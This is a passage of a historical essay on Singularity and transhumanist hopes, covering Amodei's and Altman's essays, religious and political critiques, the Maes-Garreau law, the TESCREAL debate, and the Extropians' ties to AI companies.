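The two best-known recent statements of the old hope come from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 (the critical text on Kurzweil discussed earlier has the same title), and Sam Altman of OpenAI published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. Both have a large financial interest in being believed, which is a reason to check their arguments but not to reject them.

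Amodei imagines AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." He thinks it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, preventing almost all infectious disease and most cancer, and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He is more cautious than Kurzweil about speed, because experiments take time, some data don't exist, and laws and habits slow progress. He therefore asks how much extra intelligence would help with each problem.

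He disagrees with the earlier optimists about peace. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will "preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", because both sides in a conflict can use it. He wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI, stay ahead, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they join. This resembles Drexler's 1986 plan and would need the same restraint from the countries in the lead.

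Altman writes that "the takeoff has started" but that daily life will change gently. He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and argues that with both, and good government, people could in theory have anything else. He predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that the world will get rich so fast that it can consider policies it could never afford before. He thinks people will adapt, as they always have. In the late 1990s, the computer designer Danny Hillis similarly told Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

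| Old reason | Amodei (2024) | Altman (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter minds are wiser | No: developers must make AI safe | No: researchers must first solve alignment |
| The new minds will be us | Plays little part | Some people may choose to connect themselves to machines |
| Plenty removes conflict | Plenty yes, peace not by itself | Mostly, with good government |
| Dispersed competition | No: democracies should lead | Yes, once the machines are safe |
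| Foresight leaves time | Yes, if people work hard at it | Yes, because society adapts quickly |

Both men have dropped the idea that a machine will find the right values by itself. They mainly keep the expectation of abundance, and the part with the most evidence is Amodei's expectation of better health. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that, in a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, screening with AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read. This is a large gain in a careful experiment, although finding more cancers doesn't always save more lives, because some would never have caused harm. AI has also made storms easier to prepare for. AFP reported in November 2026 that a Google DeepMind model forecasts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier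 models did two days ahead.

Even when AI helps discover a drug, testing it in patients takes years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for scarring of the lungs. In a trial with 71 patients, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 less. The groups were small, so the company has started a larger trial, giving the first patient a dose in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three or four more years if all goes well.

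Amodei's later companion essay about the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), quotes Joy at length on the power that technology could give to individuals. Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, accepts much of Joy's diagnosis but is building the technology anyway, for roughly the reason More gave, that less careful people would otherwise build it first.

In his essay, Altman proposes that researchers first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what people want over the long term. Companies should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. The order is sensible, because spreading a dangerous machine widely would be the worst case in Joy's arithmetic. Nobody sells superintelligence yet, but more than a billion people already use earlier AI systems, and in October 2026 METR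 still could not confirm that one leading company had solved the alignment problem.

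## Whether the expectation was a forecast or a faith

Scholars of religion, historians and political critics have mostly asked why people found these hopes persuasive, rather than assessing the engineering. Their answers may explain Moravec's or Drexler's motives, but they do not show whether an assembler will work. The answers can still be useful, because people who believe something for reasons other than the evidence tend to make particular mistakes.

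### An apocalypse with computers

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found that writers in both genres feel out of place in the present world, long for a heavenly one, and expect people to receive purified bodies so that they can live there.

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, apply this mainly to Moravec and Kurzweil. On their reading, both men separate mind from body and are frustrated that people learn slowly and die. Both look forward to a universe full of computation, which Moravec called the "Mind Fire" and Kurzweil described as the universe "waking up". They expect people to enter it by moving their minds into machines. The order of events is also similar.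 In one Christian tradition, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the world is finally destroyed and a new Jerusalem is created. In Moravec's account, robots likewise keep people in comfort for a time before machine life leaves biology behind.

Geraci's category fits Moravec closely, partly because Geraci drew it from Moravec's and Kurzweil's books. It fits the others less well. Vinge expected a sudden break but did not promise salvation, and Drexler wanted to repair the body rather than leave it. In 1990 Kurzweil expected no break at all, but over the next fifteen years his views took on most of the features Geraci describes.

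James Hughes, a sociologist and former director of the World Transhumanist Association, places these hopes in a much longer history. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008), he defines millennialism as the expectation that a redeemer will raise up the righteous when this world is destroyed and a perfect one replaces it. He finds it in many cultures, for example among Chinese peasants who followed rebels claiming to be the coming Buddha. He also includes revolutionary socialism and fascism, which promised the same things without God.

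Hughes is most useful on the errors that go with such beliefs. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, summarizes four of them, and the history of this expectation contains a fair example of each:

- Utopian optimism makes people underestimate catastrophes. More dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger.
- Apocalyptic pessimism makes them overestimate catastrophes. Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was likely within 20 years.
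- Fatalism makes them passive. Kurzweil compared ethical debates to stones in a stream.
- Messianism makes them trust only their own group to save everyone. The young Yudkowsky hoped that a small institute would build the superintelligence that rescued humanity.

The hopeful believers also differ. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an article in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, likens technological optimism to postmillennialism, the Christian belief that people will build the golden age themselves and Christ will return after it. This comparison fits More, who wanted people to get to work. Premillennialists expect Christ to return first and begin the golden age himself, which is closer to waiting for a superhuman machine that settles everything.

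### California after the limits to growth

The religious reading does not explain why so many of these books and groups appeared in the late 1980s, or why so many of their readers lived in California. In *California Dreamin'*, the historian Patrick McCray begins with the gloom of the 1970s. In March 1972 the Club of Rome presented *The Limits to Growth*, which set off a fierce debate about whether societies had to stop growing to avoid running out of resources. Four years later Governor Jerry Brown told the California assembly, "We are entering an era of limits."

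Some engineers refused to accept this, and McCray calls them "visioneers" because they supported their vision of a changed society with detailed calculations. The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill designed self-contained colonies in space and estimated that the first would cost about $30 billion, not much more than the Apollo programme. Drexler, then a student at MIT, also disliked the talk of limits. He worked as O'Neill's research assistant and wrote in 1977, "I probably won't die on this planet." Even Brown changed his mind, and in August of that year he told an audience that the only question about space colonies was "when and how".

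Drexler turned from space colonies to molecular engineering in the late 1970s. He could see both as ways past the same limits, since colonists could use sunlight and minerals from beyond the Earth, and molecular assemblers could make goods cleanly from cheap atoms. When he and Christine Peterson started the Foresight Institute, they first recruited people they knew from the campaign for space colonies.

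Much of the money came from the software industry. John Walker of Autodesk, which sold design programs, supported Drexler's ideas and saw a future market in programs for designing molecules. Mitch Kapor, who later bet against Kurzweil on the Turing test, was another early donor. Peterson thought that programmers liked the idea that they "could do with atoms what you can do with bits". In 1992 the Association of American Publishers named *Nanosystems* the year's best book in computer science, though it was about chemistry and machinery.

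This history helps to explain the belief in convergence. The people who wanted space colonies, molecular machines, frozen bodies that doctors could revive and a worldwide library of linked documents were often friends, and sometimes the same people. A newsletter from the cryonics organization Alcor cited molecular engineering as a means of revival two years before *Engines of Creation* came out. Someone who met all these ideas at the same conferences would naturally think they belonged together, whether or not progress in one did much for the others.

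The group's familiarity with software may also help explain why its dates for assemblers were so poor. A programmer can copy a working program at once and run it on millions of computers, but a chemist has to test separately whether each new reaction works. People used to software could easily expect physical technology to advance faster than it did, and the group's forecasts about software did turn out better than its forecasts about physical machines.

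McCray judges the visioneers by their times and by the interest they stirred up, not by whether their machines worked. Explaining why Drexler rejected limits does not show that he was wrong to reject them. McCray also does not claim that only California could have produced such people. Kurzweil worked in Massachusetts and Moravec in Pittsburgh, though Moravec had studied at Stanford.

### A future that needs no government

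In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2002) adds a political explanation. In a poll of the Extropians' e-mail list that February and March, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15% chose other positions, most of which also favoured a minimal state. Hughes argues that the Singularity appealed to such people because, like the Second Coming, it requires no collective action. An Extropian could prepare for it by keeping up with technology.

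The same poll asked when the next breakthrough or upheaval would "radically reshape the future of humanity". The average answer was 2017, and only 21% expected no such event. The question was so loose that almost any year would have offered something that fit, so the answer is weak evidence of foresight, even though Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

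Politics does not explain the dates well. Moravec based his on the price of computing, and a socialist could have made the same calculation. The communist physicist J. D. Bernal described people merging with machines as early as 1929. In the late 1990s Bostrom and other transhumanists, many of them European, set up the World Transhumanist Association, which shared many of the Extropians' technical hopes but not their hostility to the state.

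The belief that markets correct their own mistakes and governments make things worse does better at explaining why people thought the outcome would be safe. People who held it saw less need for anyone to supervise a new technology. It also shaped the remedies they would consider. When Yudkowsky began to worry about hostile machines, he looked for a way to program kindness into them and still opposed bans.

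Hughes was arguing for a rival programme when he wrote this. He wanted transhumanists to support public regulation and fair access to new technologies, and hoped this would win them a larger following. His poll figures are still good evidence about the list, but they cover only people who chose to answer, more than ten years after the main books came out.

### What a likeness to religion can show

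Critics often treat the likeness to religion as a reason to reject the forecast. In 2014 Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will suddenly rise to heaven. The article compared Vinge's use of science fiction to a prophet's use of scripture. It also cited Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would have general intelligence within three to eight years, and quoted the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam as saying that engineers were "just building better and better specialized systems".

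Naam's description was fair at the time, because systems such as IBM's chess computer and Google's self-driving car could each do only one task. By 2026 a single AI model could write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation. The comparison with the Rapture may still describe how some believers feel, but anyone who used it to predict the next twelve years of AI research would have been badly wrong.

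A more statistical version of the argument counts failed prophecies. A February 2026 essay on the Social Science Research Council's website cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, and compares people who now fear AI to those who made the predictions. These failures are a reason to distrust anyone who offers a date on authority alone. But the list could never include a correct prediction, because nobody would survive to record it. It is also weak evidence about predictions of enormous changes that people survive, such as the industrial revolution.

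The claim that change would be rapid was mostly a forecast, judged by what its proponents would accept as evidence against it. Vinge named his years and described the signs that would show he was wrong. Moravec moved his dates when the funding he had expected did not appear. Kurzweil was harder to prove wrong, since he counted late predictions as "essentially correct", but he did publish dates that other people could check.

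The claim that the outcome would be good was closer to a faith than a forecast. Few, if any, of the optimists seem to have said what observation would persuade them that superhuman minds would not be kind, and Max More described optimism as a commitment, not a prediction. The clearest exception is Yudkowsky, who changed his mind after finding mistakes in his own arguments.

### Dates within a lifetime

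Pattie Maes found that people predicted mind uploading would arrive just in time to save them, but she did not keep the data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, turned her observation and a similar one by the journalist Joel Garreau into the Maes-Garreau law. According to The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, most favourable predictions about future technology are for dates within the forecaster's lifetime. Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity and found that about half put it before the forecaster's hundredth birthday.

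This is a weak test, because a 45-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years will be only 65 when the date comes. Many forecasters like to look about 20 years ahead, and their predictions will fit Kelly's law even if they never think about death. To detect wishful thinking, a researcher has to check whether the predicted dates vary with the forecasters' ages.

If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted that human-level AI would arrive when they reached that age, a 30-year-old would say it was 50 years away and a 60-year-old would say 20. Each extra year of age would take a year off the forecast, so the correlation between age and years to AI would be −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, in a collection of real forecasts of human-level AI.

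Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, had used an earlier version of the same collection. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and in 12 of these (22%) the predicted date fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before expected death to 30 years after it, about nine would have fallen in that ten-year window, and an excess of three is too small to mean much.

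The law fails for human-level AI in these data, though AI Impacts points out that it could still hold for uploading. Kurzweil's dates hint at a similar pattern for life extension. The Singularity he predicts for 2045 looks too late to save him, but he now expects medicine to begin outpacing ageing by 2029, which would give him a good chance of living to see it. One person's dates can't establish the pattern, and a proper test would need many forecasts about life extension from people of different ages.

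AI Impacts also suggests checking whether people who think AI will be good expect it to arrive sooner. Wishful thinking can't fully explain today's early predicted dates, since some people who expect superhuman AI soon also expect it to kill them.

Writers can also appeal to the reader's lifespan instead of their own. In 2026 Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* said that Kurzweil's predicted date of 2045 was "Within the lifespan of everyone reading this". The promise is attractive, but it is untrue for most readers over 80 unless life-extending medicine arrives first.

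### The dispute over TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more serious accusation. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to Extropianism. Rationalists here are members of a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to do as much good as they can, and longtermists think our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

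In a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, Gebru and Torres argue that these movements supply much of the motive for building machines with general intelligence, and that the movements' values come from eugenics. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper describes two waves of eugenics. The first followed Francis Galton, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within a single generation.

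Some of the links are real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. According to Globaia's digest, the paper cites 1996 messages to the Extropians' list in which leading members ranked races by intelligence. In 2023 Bostrom apologized for a message he had sent to the list in the 1990s saying that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

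These facts reflect badly on the people who wrote the messages and are evidence that the list was not free of old prejudices, but they are weaker evidence about the aims of AI companies. Governments that adopted eugenics sterilized people by force, whereas More wanted to keep the state out of reproduction entirely. Most of what Vinge, Drexler and Moravec argued has nothing to do with breeding. The closest resemblance to eugenics is in attitude. Someone who values minds mainly for their intelligence may care little about people with less of it, as Moravec seemed to when he compared humanity to a rocket's discarded stage.

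In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts that people in these movements share assumptions, such as that AI will matter enormously and that the future will soon become very strange, but denies that they share an ideology. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it costs lives. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both look like believers in liberal democracy to a medieval peasant. Andreessen took the "TESCREAL" label as a compliment and, according to Torres (2023) in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

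Torres charges that this is a secular religion. Brennan answers that people without a god have long looked for meaning in improving the world, and that if this is enough to make a religion, "I'm all for religion." Hughes has also defended the movements, although he himself had compared singularitarians to millennial sects. In a reply with "Conspiracy Theories" in its title, listed in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), he and the researcher Eli Sennesh call for a left-wing futurism instead.

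Torres's strongest point is that a promise of paradise can excuse almost anything done to reach it. The young Yudkowsky's willingness to accept even human extinction is an example. He abandoned that view within a few years, and Brennan says that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on such reasoning. Brennan also thinks that the practical disagreement is mostly about facts. Whatever their philosophy, people who believe that AI could kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, and others will not.

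The science writer Adam Becker argues more broadly in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that technology billionaires use dreams of superintelligence and space colonies to present the growth of their companies as a moral duty and to treat political problems as technical ones. In an Atlantic article quoted by Religion News Service, he adds that people who predict doom "serve the same interests" as people who predict salvation, because both make AI seem all-powerful.

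Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they want an international halt, which would cost the AI companies most of their value. A company that quotes their warnings to impress investors is not doing what they asked. But Becker's claim is about the effect of the warnings, and the companies' history gives it some support.

### From the mailing list to the AI companies

People, meetings and money connect the Extropians' world to today's institutions. These links are a matter of record:

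| From | To | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, who took part in the list's debates in the 1990s | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford (2005–2024) | He founded it, and Drexler later worked there |
| Yudkowsky, on the list from 1996 | Singularity Institute (2000), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | He co-founded it |
| Kurzweil's 1999 book | DeepMind (2010) | Its co-founder Shane Legg says the book helped to form his expectation of human-level AI by about 2028 |
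| The Singularity Institute's 2010 conference | DeepMind | Its founders met the investor Peter Thiel there, and his fund backed them |
| Yudkowsky's essays | Anthropic (2021) | They drew in Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led the company's first large funding round |

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted OpenAI to stop, but nothing in the record makes the claim implausible. Warnings about superhuman machines persuaded some readers that such machines were possible, and a few of those readers had the money or skill to try building them.

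Other alleged links depend on guesses about motive. Legg read Kurzweil, but that does not show that DeepMind's researchers want to upload their minds. Nor is Anthropic an Extropian company because Tallinn invested in it. He has said that he invests in AI companies partly to influence them towards safety. The claim that companies pursue general AI because of eugenics needs evidence about what their founders and staff believe, and tracing their ideas to the same mailing list thirty years ago does not provide it. Profit and scientific curiosity would explain much of the companies' behaviour.

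The Extropians also contributed little to the methods that made modern AI work. Geoffrey Hinton and other university researchers kept working on neural networks through decades when most of the field had lost interest, and in 2012 Hinton and two of his students built AlexNet. The list's members and their readers had more influence on what people hoped and feared AI would become, and on who funded the first companies that set out to build a general intelligence.
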